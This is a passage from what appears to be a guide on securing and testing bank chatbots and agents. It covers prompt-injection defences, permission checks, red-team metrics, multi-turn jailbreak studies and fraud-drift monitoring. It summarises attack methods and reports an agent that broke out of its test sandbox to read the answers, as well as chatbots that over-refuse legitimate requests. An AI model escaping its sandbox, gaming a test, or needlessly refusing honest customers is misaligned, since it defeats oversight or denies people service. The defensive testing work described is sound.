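Developers can also train the model to ignore injected instructions. *StruQ* (2024) uses reserved markers to separate the instruction from the data, and a filter removes those markers from any outside text. Developers then train the model on examples in which the data contains an injected instruction and the correct answer ignores it. *SecAlign* (2024) gives the model two answers to each prompt that contains an injection, one that does the original task and one that follows the injected instruction, and trains it to prefer the first.

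StruQ and SecAlign both did well in their developers' own tests. StruQ stopped every attack in one important family, including nine variants that imitated its markers. SecAlign also resisted injections in Chinese and Spanish. But both were weaker when the injection came at the start of the data, because in training it had always come at the end.

Jia and colleagues retested the released models on a wider range of tasks. Scores in the table run from 0 to 1. A high score is good for ordinary tasks, but for attacks it means the model did the attacker's task well.

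| Model (Llama-3-8B) | Ordinary tasks | Known handwritten attack | Known automated attack | Automated attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.65 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

Both defences stopped most handwritten attacks but made the model noticeably worse at its job. SecAlign was clearly stronger, but the adapted attack scored 0.88 against it on a second set of questions. The automated attacks used only 50 cases in the first set and 25 in the second, so small differences mean little. These attacks also require a copy of the model, which outsiders can get if a bank builds its chatbot on a freely available one.

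Nasr and colleagues got similar results with a later version, Meta SecAlign, on AgentDojo, a test suite of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. The suite's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, and the adaptive search 96%.

*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests a new training method on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using a small Llama model. Attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time with no defence, 1.4% with Meta SecAlign and 5.6% with the new method. With no attack, the undefended model and Meta SecAlign each completed only a quarter of the tasks, and the new method completed 44%. These completion rates are too low for a customer-facing chatbot. They may also partly explain the low attack rates, because an agent that fails at most tasks may fail at the attacker's too. Given the 96% result, a bank should treat any low attack rate as provisional until someone has tried an adaptive attack.

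Training is still worthwhile, since it lowers the number of attacks that other controls have to stop. A bank that rents its model usually can't do this training itself, but it can ask the supplier which attacks it tested and whether the testers adapted their attacks to the defence.

### Keeping untrusted text away from sensitive tools

Another approach is to assume that some injections will fool the model and to limit the harm they can cause. The software labels every piece of text by its source. It treats Ruth's own message as a trusted source of requests about her account, but not a merchant's name or an uploaded invoice. The software keeps the label whenever it copies the text, and it blocks any sensitive tool call that depends on untrusted text.

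A language model does not keep the texts it processes separate, so a merchant's text may influence any output that comes after it. The software therefore has to treat all of that output as untrusted. A strict bank could disable the limit-increase tool for the rest of the conversation. That is simple and safe, but nearly every useful answer about a card payment involves a merchant's name, so the tool would hardly ever be available.

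The bank can avoid this by dividing the work between two models. The first receives only Ruth's message and writes a plan to look up the latest refusal, explain it, and then open a limit application. The second reads the payment record but has no tools, and can only return a reason from a fixed list, such as "over limit" or "possible fraud". Ordinary code carries out the plan and passes the reason along. A malicious merchant name might still make the second model pick the wrong reason, giving Ruth a false explanation, but it cannot add a step to the plan.

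This design handles some honest requests badly. If Ruth uploads a plumber's invoice and asks the chatbot to pay it, the payee and the amount have to come from the untrusted document. The bank can ask her to confirm both, but this protects her only if she notices a wrong account number. The labels are also reliable only if the bank knows who wrote each piece of text. For example, an internal help page that any employee can edit may deserve less trust than its address suggests.

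### Permission checks outside the model

Many systems give the chatbot a single login with broad access to the customer database and instruct the model to discuss only the current customer's account. The database then accepts any request from the chatbot, so customers' privacy depends on the model following its instructions.

Instructions to the model are weak protection against attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested two ways of strengthening them with extra wording: marking the trusted text, and repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to the defense succeeded more than 95% of the time. Louck and colleagues got a sample shopping agent with the same weakness to fetch other customers' payment details.

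The bank can remove the choice from the model by changing what the tool accepts:

```
Unsafe:  get_refusals(customer = [number written by the model])
Safer:   get_refusals()   [server adds the customer from the login]
```

Like the wallet token in Louck and colleagues' A-VIP defence, the safer version gives the model no way to specify another customer. The server also passes the database a short-lived token that carries only Ruth's access rights, so the database refuses requests for anyone else's records. The attacker's wording can't change this, because the code that controls access never reads it.

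The same access rights have to apply everywhere customer data might be stored. If the chatbot saves common answers for reuse and Ruth's answer is saved among them, the next customer may see it without any tool call. Saved conversations and search indexes need the same separation. The bank should also leave out tools the chatbot doesn't need, because a chatbot with no tool for changing phone numbers can't change one, whatever text it receives.

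The nearest measurement comes from *LivePI* (2026), which attacked a general assistant, not a bank's chatbot. The assistant could use email, private files, firewall settings and cryptocurrency wallets. A defence combining seven custom policy rules with a set of standard ones reduced the attack success rate to 0% and did little harm to the assistant's performance on 123 ordinary tasks. The researchers wrote the custom rules for the same risks they tested, so this result is less impressive than it looks. It does show that a few simple rules can cover a known set of dangerous actions, and a bank has an advantage because it knows exactly which actions its chatbot can take.

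The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial supervisor, has proposed a similar design for the finance industry. Its July 2026 white paper sets out checkpoints that verify and record an agent's proposed action before the agent carries it out, according to The Business Times' *How banks in Singapore put agentic AI to work*. The checks include whether the agent is registered and which controls apply to the action.

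Permission checks don't stop harmful actions that Ruth is allowed to take. For example, she can freeze her own card, so an injected instruction that makes the chatbot freeze it will pass. Actions that are costly or hard to reverse therefore need her confirmation on a screen the model doesn't control. The checks also don't prevent false explanations or bad advice, because the chatbot doesn't need permission to write a reply. For those, the bank has to rely on accurate sources, output checks and a quick way to reach a member of staff.

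### Refusing honest customers

Every measurement of a chatbot's protection needs to include the share of legitimate requests it refuses, because a chatbot could prevent all leaks by refusing every request.

*Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) gave each model 80 legitimate tasks, 40 in Chinese and 40 in English. GPT-5.4, the base model that best resisted attacks, refused 45% of the Chinese requests, even though a check had confirmed they were legitimate, and completed only 27.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 37.5% in Chinese and 7.5% in English. Adding a defensive prompt raised GPT-5.4's refusals in Chinese to 55%. A bank that tests its chatbot only in English could miss frequent refusals of legitimate requests from customers who use other languages.

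The effect of a safeguard also depends on the model it protects. In *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026), adding the classifier Llama Guard 4 to Claude Haiku doubled the number of failed tasks from 10 to 20, and 18 of the 20 were refusals. With a Llama model that already refused often, failures fell from 45 to 32, and 29 of the 32 were refusals. Paraphrasing text before the model reads it produced no refusals on any of the three models tested, but in a bank the paraphrase would have to keep every amount and date intact.

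*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that rule-based checks were the most likely to refuse safe prompts. Its main example is a filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability. A customer who types in a hurry, mixes two languages or pastes in a transaction code could easily produce such text. Self-Defend, a different defence, fully refused more than half of one set of safe prompts when used with Google's Gemma model.

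A bank can easily check how often a new safeguard wrongly refuses customer questions. Before launch, it can run the thousands of real questions it already has through the safeguard and have staff read a sample of the refusals.

### Failures on the public record

The clearest documented failure at a bank was a false alarm, in which the chatbot of the British bank Virgin Money told off a customer for typing the word "virgin" (Hogg, *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word 'virgin'*, 2025). A filter for offensive words would produce this error if it had no exception for the bank's own name. One test with ordinary customer questions would probably have caught it.

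EMARKETER's *Two legal cases highlight what could go wrong with banks’ AI chatbots* describes the best-known case of false chatbot advice, in which a Canadian court ruled against Air Canada after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about its funeral policy. The court rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and a bank that makes the same argument should expect the same result. In guidelines published on 7 October 2026, MAS holds financial firms accountable for chatbots that leak data or give inaccurate information, even when another company built the software, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*.

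The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has reported receiving complaints about financial chatbots. In its review, the CFPB (2023) warned that some customers could not get help suited to their problem, and said that chatbots must obey the same consumer laws as the processes they replace.

Public evidence of attacks on live bank chatbots is limited. Banks have little reason to publish such incidents, and a customer who receives a wrong answer may never find out, so the small number of public reports is weak evidence of how often these systems fail.

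### The Singapore banks' handbook

Ten banks, including DBS, HSBC and JPMorgan Chase, contributed to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025). Some of its guardrails are processes, such as staff training and human review. The technical guardrails are 24 controls in four groups, each with a rough rating of how hard it is to implement.

| Group | What a bank does | Difficulty |
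|---|---|---|
| Filtering and control | Give the model standing instructions, adjust its settings, screen customers' prompts, and check answers for accuracy and relevance | Lower |
| Customised model design | Retrain the model on the bank's own material, supply it with passages from trusted sources, or choose a smaller and more predictable model | Higher |
| Red teaming | Attack the system with hostile and unusual prompts before launch and periodically afterwards | Moderate |
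| Prompt design | Break questions into steps, set limits on the task, include sample safe replies, and keep tested prompts in a shared library | Lower |

Under the handbook, not every system needs every control. A simple internal tool may need only a few, while a complex customer-facing one may need them all. The handbook also says a bank should not go ahead with a use of AI it cannot afford to control properly.

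The handbook cites the members' experience with more than thirty uses of generative AI as evidence, which is a good reason to think the controls are practical. However, the chapter on the controls gives no error rates or attack success rates with and without each one, so a bank can't tell from it which work best. The two worked examples cover summarising documents and writing code, not answering customers.

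For Ruth's question, the handbook's larger gap is its scope. It leaves data leaks to other committees of the association, and none of its 24 technical controls checks a tool call against the logged-in customer's rights. A bank could adopt all 24 and still let the model's output determine whose records are opened. The controls mainly address invented facts, bias and offensive language, and are less suited to stopping a determined attacker.

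The handbook's title page is dated May 2025, although the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's note *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* gives the handbook's publication date as 24 March 2026. The reissued text therefore predates Nasr and colleagues' October 2025 results, which bear directly on its advice about filters and prompts. The Association of Banks in Singapore has since written a companion guide on testing whether such guardrails work. On its *AI & Data Management* page, the association presents the guide as a complement to the new MAS guidelines.

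## Adversarial testing of financial chatbots and agents

Adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, means deliberately attacking one's own system. A bank needs it to find out whether the checks around its chatbot work. Ordinary testing shows whether the chatbot can tell a customer why her card was refused, while adversarial testing shows whether a stranger could use the same chatbot to read her records.

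### One test from start to finish

Before a bank launches a chatbot that can look up refused payments, its testers start by defining the forbidden outcome precisely enough that two people would agree on whether it happened. "A customer logged in to one account obtains data from another" is precise enough, while "the chatbot behaves unsafely" is too vague. The testers can then fill the other test accounts with unique invented values and use a short program to search every reply for them.

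Testers also decide what access and knowledge the attacker has, and how many attempts to allow. A realistic attacker has a genuine customer login and can write text into a payment reference, but cannot see the bank's code. The test is worth repeating with attackers who know how the defences work, because such details leak. The limit might be 200 conversations of up to ten messages each. If the limit isn't stated, a failed attack is hard to interpret, because the testers may just have given up early.

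People and programs tend to produce different attacks. Fraud analysts know the stories that criminals tell call-centre staff, and a language model can rewrite one story in hundreds of ways. For *FinVault*, a test of financial agents, compliance and security experts wrote the first attacks, language models produced variants, and experts checked the results (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The test also includes 107 legitimate requests, to catch defences that block honest customers.

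Testers should run these tests on the complete system, with its login, document search, filters, tools and permission checks set up as in live use. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that connecting models to tools exposes risks that are difficult to observe when testing the model alone. Testing the model alone can also overstate the risk, because a model may agree to fetch another customer's record but the database may then block the request. Testers should run each attempt several times because a model's answers vary.

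To judge the results, testers should first check what the system did. A program can compare the test accounts before and after each conversation and list the tool calls. People or a language model then read the replies for harms that those checks would miss, such as false advice.

When an attack succeeds, the bank should fix its cause and not just block its wording. If the attack worked because a tool accepted a customer number written by the model, a filter for the testers' phrase would stop only that phrase. After the fix, the testers rerun the attack along with new variants, and rerun the legitimate requests to check that they still work. They repeat the whole test after every change to the model, its standing instructions or its tools. A supplier can change a rented model without the bank's involvement, so the contract should require notice of changes.

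### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate:

```
attack success rate = attempts that achieve their goal ÷ all attempts
```

Attack success rate can mislead because it counts all failures equally, however serious they are. Suppose chatbots A and B each face 100 attacks. A fails ten times, always trivially, for example by recommending a rival bank's card. B fails twice, and both times it releases another customer's account data. The bank should not launch B, even though B's attack success rate is 2% and A's is 10%.

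The simplest remedy is to report each kind of harm separately. If the bank wants a single number, it can weight the failures by severity. With a weight of 1 for a trivial failure and 100 for a data release, A's 10 trivial failures score 10 and B's two data releases score 200. B ranks worse than A whenever a data release counts more than five times as much as a trivial failure. Because the ranking depends on the weights, the bank should choose them before it sees the results.

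The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that many published rates give the share of attack goals achieved, often after many tries at each goal. If one try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent tries is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^K
```

Chouldechova and colleagues examined one study that allowed 392 tries. With that many, an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Another study allowed about 50 tries per goal and reported an 88% success rate for its best attack on one of Meta's older models. Chouldechova and colleagues reached 83% on the same model by sending the plain request 50 times with the randomness of its answers turned up, though they used a different judge to decide whether an attack had succeeded.

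The two ways of counting can rank systems differently. Yang and colleagues tried eight classes of attack on each of 107 weaknesses. Attacks succeeded slightly less often against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 (6.7% of attempts) than against Claude Sonnet 4.5 (7.4%), but at least one attack worked on 28 of the weaknesses with Haiku and only 22 with Sonnet. A criminal needs just one attack that works, so the second count is probably more useful to a bank.

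### Weighting failures by harm

In *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (March 2026), Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali proposed a weighted harm score. They sent 989 prompts about financial misconduct, from market manipulation to loan fraud, to nine models that anyone can download. The researchers work for Domyn, an AI company whose small model was one of the nine.

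Three language models judged every answer. Each judge labelled it a refusal, a safe alternative (a refusal with lawful general information) or a harmful disclosure, and an attack succeeded if at least two judges chose the last. The judges also rated severity and noted any legal or ethical disclaimer. With the researchers' settings, the score for one answer is:

```
score = 0.5·SA − 0.5·HD·w·(1 − 0.2·d) − 0.1·H
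```

SA and HD are the shares of judges who chose "safe alternative" and "harmful disclosure". *w* is the average severity rating from the judges who saw harm, with low counted as 1/3, medium as 2/3 and high as 1. *d* is the share of judges who noticed a disclaimer, which can reduce the penalty by at most a fifth. H measures disagreement, from 0 when all three judges choose the same label to 1 when each chooses a different one. The Risk-Adjusted Harm Score (RAHS) is the average over all answers, and higher is better.

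An answer scores −0.5 if all three judges label it a severe disclosure without a disclaimer, and about −0.22 if one of them instead labels it a safe alternative.

This score would not solve the problem of chatbots A and B, because a severe failure counts only three times as much as a minor one. If the judges always agree, there are no disclaimers, and both chatbots plainly refuse every other attempt, A's ten low-severity failures give it −0.017 and B's two severe ones give it −0.010, so B still looks better. The credit for safe alternatives can also outweigh severe disclosures. A chatbot that gives 60 safe alternatives and 40 severe disclosures scores +0.10, while one that plainly refuses all 100 prompts scores 0. A bank that borrows the formula should widen the gaps between the severity weights and report helpful refusals separately.

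Dimino and colleagues ran the test first with single prompts, then with up to five rounds in which an attacking model received the judges' reasons and generated another attack.

| Model | Success rate, single prompt | Success rate, five rounds | RAHS, single prompt | RAHS, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 53.3% | 95.9% | −0.211 | −0.266 |
| Qwen3-30B | 59.4% | 80.1% | −0.248 | −0.271 |
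| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 79.1% | 98.9% | −0.266 | −0.304 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.9% | 98.3% | −0.298 | −0.321 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.7% | 98.9% | −0.324 | −0.341 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 87.4% | 98.6% | −0.318 | −0.338 |
| domyn-small-9B | 87.9% | 98.3% | −0.301 | −0.329 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.5% | 99.5% | −0.309 | −0.338 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 91.7% | 98.6% | −0.339 | −0.363 |

The score adds some information once nearly every attack succeeds. After five rounds, Olmo disclosed harmful material slightly less often than Qwen3-32B but had a worse score. The researchers also conclude that disclosures become more severe in later rounds, but these figures do not establish this. The attack success rate against Qwen3-32B rose by about 12% of its starting value and the model's penalty rose by about 9%, so the larger number of disclosures could explain the entire increase in the penalty.

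The high rates also call for some caution, because the researchers' standing instructions told the models to explain financial crime frankly, while a bank's would tell them not to.

### Conversations of several turns

In *Learning to Conceal Risk*, Cheng, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that disguise an illegal aim as ordinary professional business. They used 522 requests covering six kinds of misconduct, including tax evasion and insider trading. One language model wrote an opening message and up to five follow-ups, adjusting its wording after each refusal. In the stronger version, a small extra model learned from earlier successes how much to hide the risk. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged whether each attack had worked.

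| Model | One follow-up | Five follow-ups | Five follow-ups, stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.7% | 71.1% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 66.3% | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5% | 95.2% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 79.9% | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.8% | 97.7% | 98.1% |
| o1 | 71.1% | 97.9% | 98.3% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.1% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
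| Qwen2.5 72B | 68.0% | 98.5% | 98.7% |

On GPT-4o, a single message succeeded 43.1% of the time and the conversation 97.5%. Follow-ups that were not adapted to the refusals still reached 92.0%, so persistence explains most of the gain. Some of the gain may come from having more tries. By the formula above, six independent tries at 43.1% would succeed about 97% of the time. Real tries are not independent, because some requests are harder than others, but a fairer comparison would have given the single-message attack six tries as well.

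A single-message attack can succeed where a longer one fails. An older method that escalates gradually over several messages had an average success rate of only 27% across the nine models and never worked on Claude Sonnet 4. A single-message attack that disguised the request as a programming task worked on that model 78% of the time. A bank therefore needs to test both kinds. Adding safety instructions to the prompt helped only a little. The best of four such defences reduced the stronger attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 98.7% to 84.9%.

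*Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (Ding, Xiao and colleagues, first published in December 2025) compares 22 models on CNFinBench, a set of 29 financial tasks. The benchmark includes 321 hostile conversations of four turns each. In 171, an outsider seeks help with a crime; in 100, the attacker poses as an employee or trusted colleague; and in 50, the attacker promotes irrational investment beliefs. Each conversation starts with 100 points and loses points for every violation, with larger deductions for severe ones. The resulting safety scores cannot be compared with Cheng and colleagues' figures, which are attack success rates.

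The models did worst against the supposed insiders. The table compares those conversations with single-message attacks on the same kind of security.

| Model | Single-message safety score | Four-turn safety score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.1 | 57.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.7 | 61.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 76.5 | 34.5 |
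| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.3 | 32.2 |

The two columns use different scoring methods, so the size of the drop means little, but the change in ranking is more informative. GPT-5 ranked first of the 22 models on single messages but tied for tenth in the conversations. The average number of violations per turn rose from 0.25 in the first turn to 0.95 in the second, then more slowly to 1.40 in the fourth, an increase that a bank would miss if it tested only opening messages.

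### Agents that can change an account

Cheng's and Dimino's teams tested what models write. Yang and colleagues gave ten models tools and writable databases in 31 simulated financial workflows. They counted an attack as successful only if it had a verifiable effect in the simulated environment. Success rates ranged from 6.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. In the payment workflows, they ranged from 6.2% to 41.1%.

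The most recent test of banking agents is *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026), which is unrelated to the fraud-model test of the same name by Zeng and colleagues. The agent works for a fictional bank with 125 customers, 17 tools and 698 internal documents, and a language model plays a dishonest caller. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash handled 64.5% of the 107 attacks safely, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra 57.9%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 53.3% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 49.5%. The rest count as successful attacks, but the caller did not always get what he wanted, because an agent also failed if it missed the warning sign of fraud or passed the case to a colleague with the wrong reason.

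The models did worst on attacks involving money mules, people who let criminals move stolen money through their accounts. No model handled more than two of these nine attacks safely. In another group of 17 attacks, something said earlier in the conversation makes a later, ordinary-looking request unsafe. For example, a caller admits that the money belongs to someone else and then asks for a routine transfer. The two stronger models handled eight and nine of these safely, and the other two handled four each.

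Those results apply when the agent's document search returns the right policy. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find the policy itself, its safe share fell from 64.5% to 51.0%, so the same model can be less safe in a bank with a poor search system. Pai and Xian describe their results as preliminary. They ran each attack once, did not test legitimate requests, and used one small model, GPT-5.4 Nano, both to play the caller and to judge the outcome. They also published no results for Claude or OpenAI's main GPT models as the bank's agent.

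### Judges that make mistakes

People cannot read every conversation in a large test, so researchers usually have a language model judge them. A judge that sees only text can count a harm that never occurred. In *SafeClawBench* (2026), human reviewers examined 240 replies from attacked agents and found that 147 met the attack's goal in words, but only 63 came with evidence of harm. Missing a real harm may be more dangerous. Pai and Xian warn that a judge can pass an agent that reads out a customer's details and then ends with a proper refusal.

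Judges can also distort comparisons between systems. Suppose attacks succeed half the time against two chatbots, and a judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. With the first chatbot, it recognises 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failed attacks. With the second, those figures are 90% and 30%. The measured rates are then:

```
first chatbot:   0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 46%
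second chatbot:  0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 60%
```

This is essentially an example of Chouldechova and colleagues', who recommend checking the judge separately for each system and each type of attack.

Published checks of judges are often weaker than they look. Cheng and colleagues had three people with finance backgrounds label 200 GPT-4o conversations, and their judge agreed with the majority 97.5% of the time. But the people labelled 97% of the attacks successful, so a judge that labelled every attack successful would have agreed with them almost as often. The published figures imply that only six attacks failed and that the judge counted three of those as successes. The check therefore provides very little evidence of how the judge would perform on a well-defended chatbot, where most attacks fail.

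Ding and colleagues report an average agreement of 0.74 between experts and judges, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But their appendix describes a calculation across pairs of annotators, so the figure might only show that the experts agreed with one another. Dimino and colleagues' main paper includes no comparison with experts. A bank should have its own staff label a sample that contains many successful and many failed attacks. It should use ordinary code for anything code can check.

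### Familiar questions and fixed attacks

Cheng and colleagues took 240 of their 522 requests from older public test sets. A model's training data may have included these requests, and its developer may have trained it to refuse them, so it can score well without being safer against new requests. Pai and Xian recommend keeping some tests hidden for this reason. A bank can write its own tests and not share them with its suppliers.

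Public prompt sets can also make a model look worse than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that a study had presented as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that only one of the ten would clearly break the rules if a model answered it.

Testing a chatbot against a fixed list of attacks measures only its resistance to those attacks. Nemotron-3-Nano-30B seemed fairly robust against single prompts, but almost every attack worked once the attacker could learn from refusals. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks on chatbot defences showed the same pattern. At least part of a bank's test should therefore use human or automated attackers that can see the results and try again.

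Even a careful test of a general model leaves out much of what a bank needs to know. Cheng's and Dimino's tests measure whether a model will explain financial crime, and contain no customer accounts. A bank may want to prevent such answers, but a leak of a customer's records depends on the login, the tools and the database as much as on the model. General tests can help a bank choose between models before it builds anything, but it still needs to test the finished system.

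### Keeping the test away from real customers

An agent under attack may do what the attacker wants, so testers have to make sure that a successful attack harms nobody. They should use invented customers, a payment tool connected only to a simulator, and passwords that do not work on the live system. Emails and text messages should go to a test mailbox. Each run should start from a fresh copy of the data, as in Pai and Xian's test, so that one attack cannot affect the next.

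Network limits also matter, because an agent may look for a way around its task. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to find software flaws but instead broke out of its test environment and read the answers. The paper argues that the environment must be more secure than the system under test, and that the agent must have no access to the answers. In *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents, some agents tried to get past their limits, but none succeeded in 7,224 trials. However, Google's Gemini CLI, one of the two agent programs compared, allowed every action if its safety checker failed to start.

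Testers should therefore check the limits before the run. From inside the test environment, they try to reach an outside website, the live payment system and the file of expected answers, and confirm that every attempt fails and appears in the log. They also switch off the safety checker to see whether the agent's actions stop. If the actions continue, a simple fault during the test could leave the agent without limits. These checks take minutes, and testers should repeat them whenever the setup changes.

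The same boundary makes the results more reliable. *WeClawArena* (2026), a test of agents that work for different people, sends every message and tool call through one recorded gateway. It argues that if an agent can act outside the record, nobody can reliably say whether an attack succeeded. It also reports a failed attack as "success not observed" unless the record shows that the agent refused or a control stopped it. A bank should do the same, because an attack that failed when a test server timed out is not evidence about the defence.

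## Monitoring systems in operation

Monitoring means recording what the live system does and checking the records for signs of trouble. It supplements adversarial testing, which covers only the attacks the testers tried. After launch, customers change their habits, suppliers update their models, and criminals try things the testers never thought of. Monitoring is mainly a detective control, though a monitor that checks an agent's payment before the money moves can also prevent a loss.

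### What each system should record

Suppose Ruth disputes the £140 grinder two months after the purchase. The bank needs to find out why its fraud model passed the payment, what its chatbot told her about it, and what authority the agent had.

| System | Record each time | Watch over time |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud model | Feature values, score, threshold, model version, decision and, later, whether the payment was fraud | The spread of each feature and of the scores, the share of refusals, confirmed fraud |
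| Chatbot | The customer's message, the sources fetched, the reply, and any check that blocked it | Blocked replies, complaints, requests for a human |
| Agent | Identity, mandate, every tool call and its result | New payees, failed calls, repeated payments, spending compared with the agent's past |

The bank can fill in the last row only for agents it runs itself. It receives at most an identity, a mandate and a payment from Ruth's shopping agent, and the agent's provider holds the rest of the information.

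The chatbot's log should include the version of each document the software fetched. If a help page turns out to have listed the wrong fee, the bank can then find every customer who was given it. A sudden rise in blocked replies may mean an attack or a faulty filter, so staff have to read a sample of them. If the app displays words as the model writes them, a late alarm from the monitor comes after the customer has read the harmful part. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) measures how far a model has got through its output when the monitor raises a correct alarm, as well as how many unsafe outputs the monitor catches and how many safe ones it flags.

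Whether a log of agent payments is usable can depend on small details, such as which identifiers it records. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) used live payment records to build a test of fraud against paying agents. Every payment carried an agent identifier, but only 0.47% carried a session identifier, so a monitor could have grouped very few of them by session. They also recommend giving each intended purchase its own fingerprint. If Ruth's account shows two £140 payments to the grinder shop, the fingerprint shows whether the shop charged her twice for one grinder or she bought two.

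### The population stability index

To notice drift, a bank compares this week's payments with those the fraud model learned from. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). The bank sorts payments into groups and compares each group's actual share, *a*, with its expected share, *e*:

```
PSI = Σ (a − e) · ln(a/e)
```

Suppose 50% of the training payments were under £20, 30% were between £20 and £100, and 20% were larger. This week the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%.

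```
under £20:     (0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.022
£20 to £100:   (0.3 − 0.3) × ln(0.3/0.3) = 0
over £100:     (0.3 − 0.2) × ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.041
PSI                                      = 0.063
```

No term in the population stability index (PSI) can be negative, so changes in different groups cannot cancel out. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the rule of thumb that a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. Under this rule, the bank would take no action, even though the share of payments over £100 has grown by half.

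The rule ignores the number of payments. In a sample of 50, chance alone would push the index above 0.063 about one time in five, while in a million payments it practically never would. Ordinary significance tests have the opposite problem, because in large samples they flag changes too small to matter to a bank. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a test on 100,000 customers rejects stability because the share of men has moved from 50% to 50.5%. They suggest also reporting the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the old and new shares in each group. For the distribution with an index of 0.063, the overlap is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2, so 90% of the distribution is unchanged.

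Small groups can distort the index. A group that grows from 0.1% to 2% of payments adds 0.057 by itself, and a group that is empty in one period makes the index infinite. If a bank tracks hundreds of features, some will also cross the alert threshold by chance. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a mental-health classifier with 22 features, and a related index gave scattered alerts before any drift began. The classifier's precision later fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 without any reliable signal.

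The index does not show what caused a change because its formula contains only shares. Christmas shopping, inflation, a currency-conversion bug and a fraud gang buying televisions could all produce the same value of 0.063. A phone update that alters how the bank identifies devices can also change the index, because it flags thousands of people as using a "new device" when their risk is the same as before. To find the cause, an analyst has to break the change down by merchant, country and app version.

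Fraud is also too rare to move the index much. Suppose a bank handles a million payments, including 1,000 frauds, and thieves add another 1,000 frauds, all over £100. Fraud has doubled, but if nothing else changed, the PSI would be about 0.000004. Thieves who matched the usual mix of amounts would not move it at all. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested the same limit on a public dataset of about 590,000 card payments. Its combination of indicators detected every simulated drift that changed the features, but missed the drift that changed only which payments were fraudulent.

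### Alerts and the people who read them

Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, of which 0.1% are fraudulent. Its fraud model catches 90% of the fraudulent payments (its recall) and flags 1% of the honest ones (its false-positive rate).

```
frauds flagged:            1,000 × 90%   =    900
honest payments flagged:   999,000 × 1%  =  9,990
precision:                 900 ÷ 10,890  ≈     8%
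```

About 11 of every 12 alerts concern an honest customer. If each alert takes an analyst five minutes, the bank needs about 120 analysts who do nothing else. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) also warn in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* that investigators may start to ignore alerts if too many are false.

If the bank raises the threshold, the false-positive rate might fall to 0.1% and recall to 60%. The model then flags 600 frauds and 999 honest payments a day, its precision rises to 38%, and 18 analysts can manage the work. But another 300 frauds get through each day. If each fraud costs £200 and an analyst costs £30 an hour, the higher threshold saves about £23,000 a day in wages and loses £60,000 to fraud. On those figures the bank should keep the lower threshold, despite its lower precision, unless it thinks that bothering 9,000 more honest customers a day costs more than the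 £37,000 difference.

A bank can reduce review costs by using two thresholds, asking customers in the app about moderately suspicious payments and sending only the most suspicious ones to analysts. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day, and measured how many of the 100 riskiest cards had been used fraudulently. On about 55 million online payments from 2014 and 2015, their best sliding-window model found an average of 37. The bank should also monitor the length of the alert queue, because a gang can easily set off hundreds of false alerts to delay the review of a real fraud.

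### When the labels arrive late

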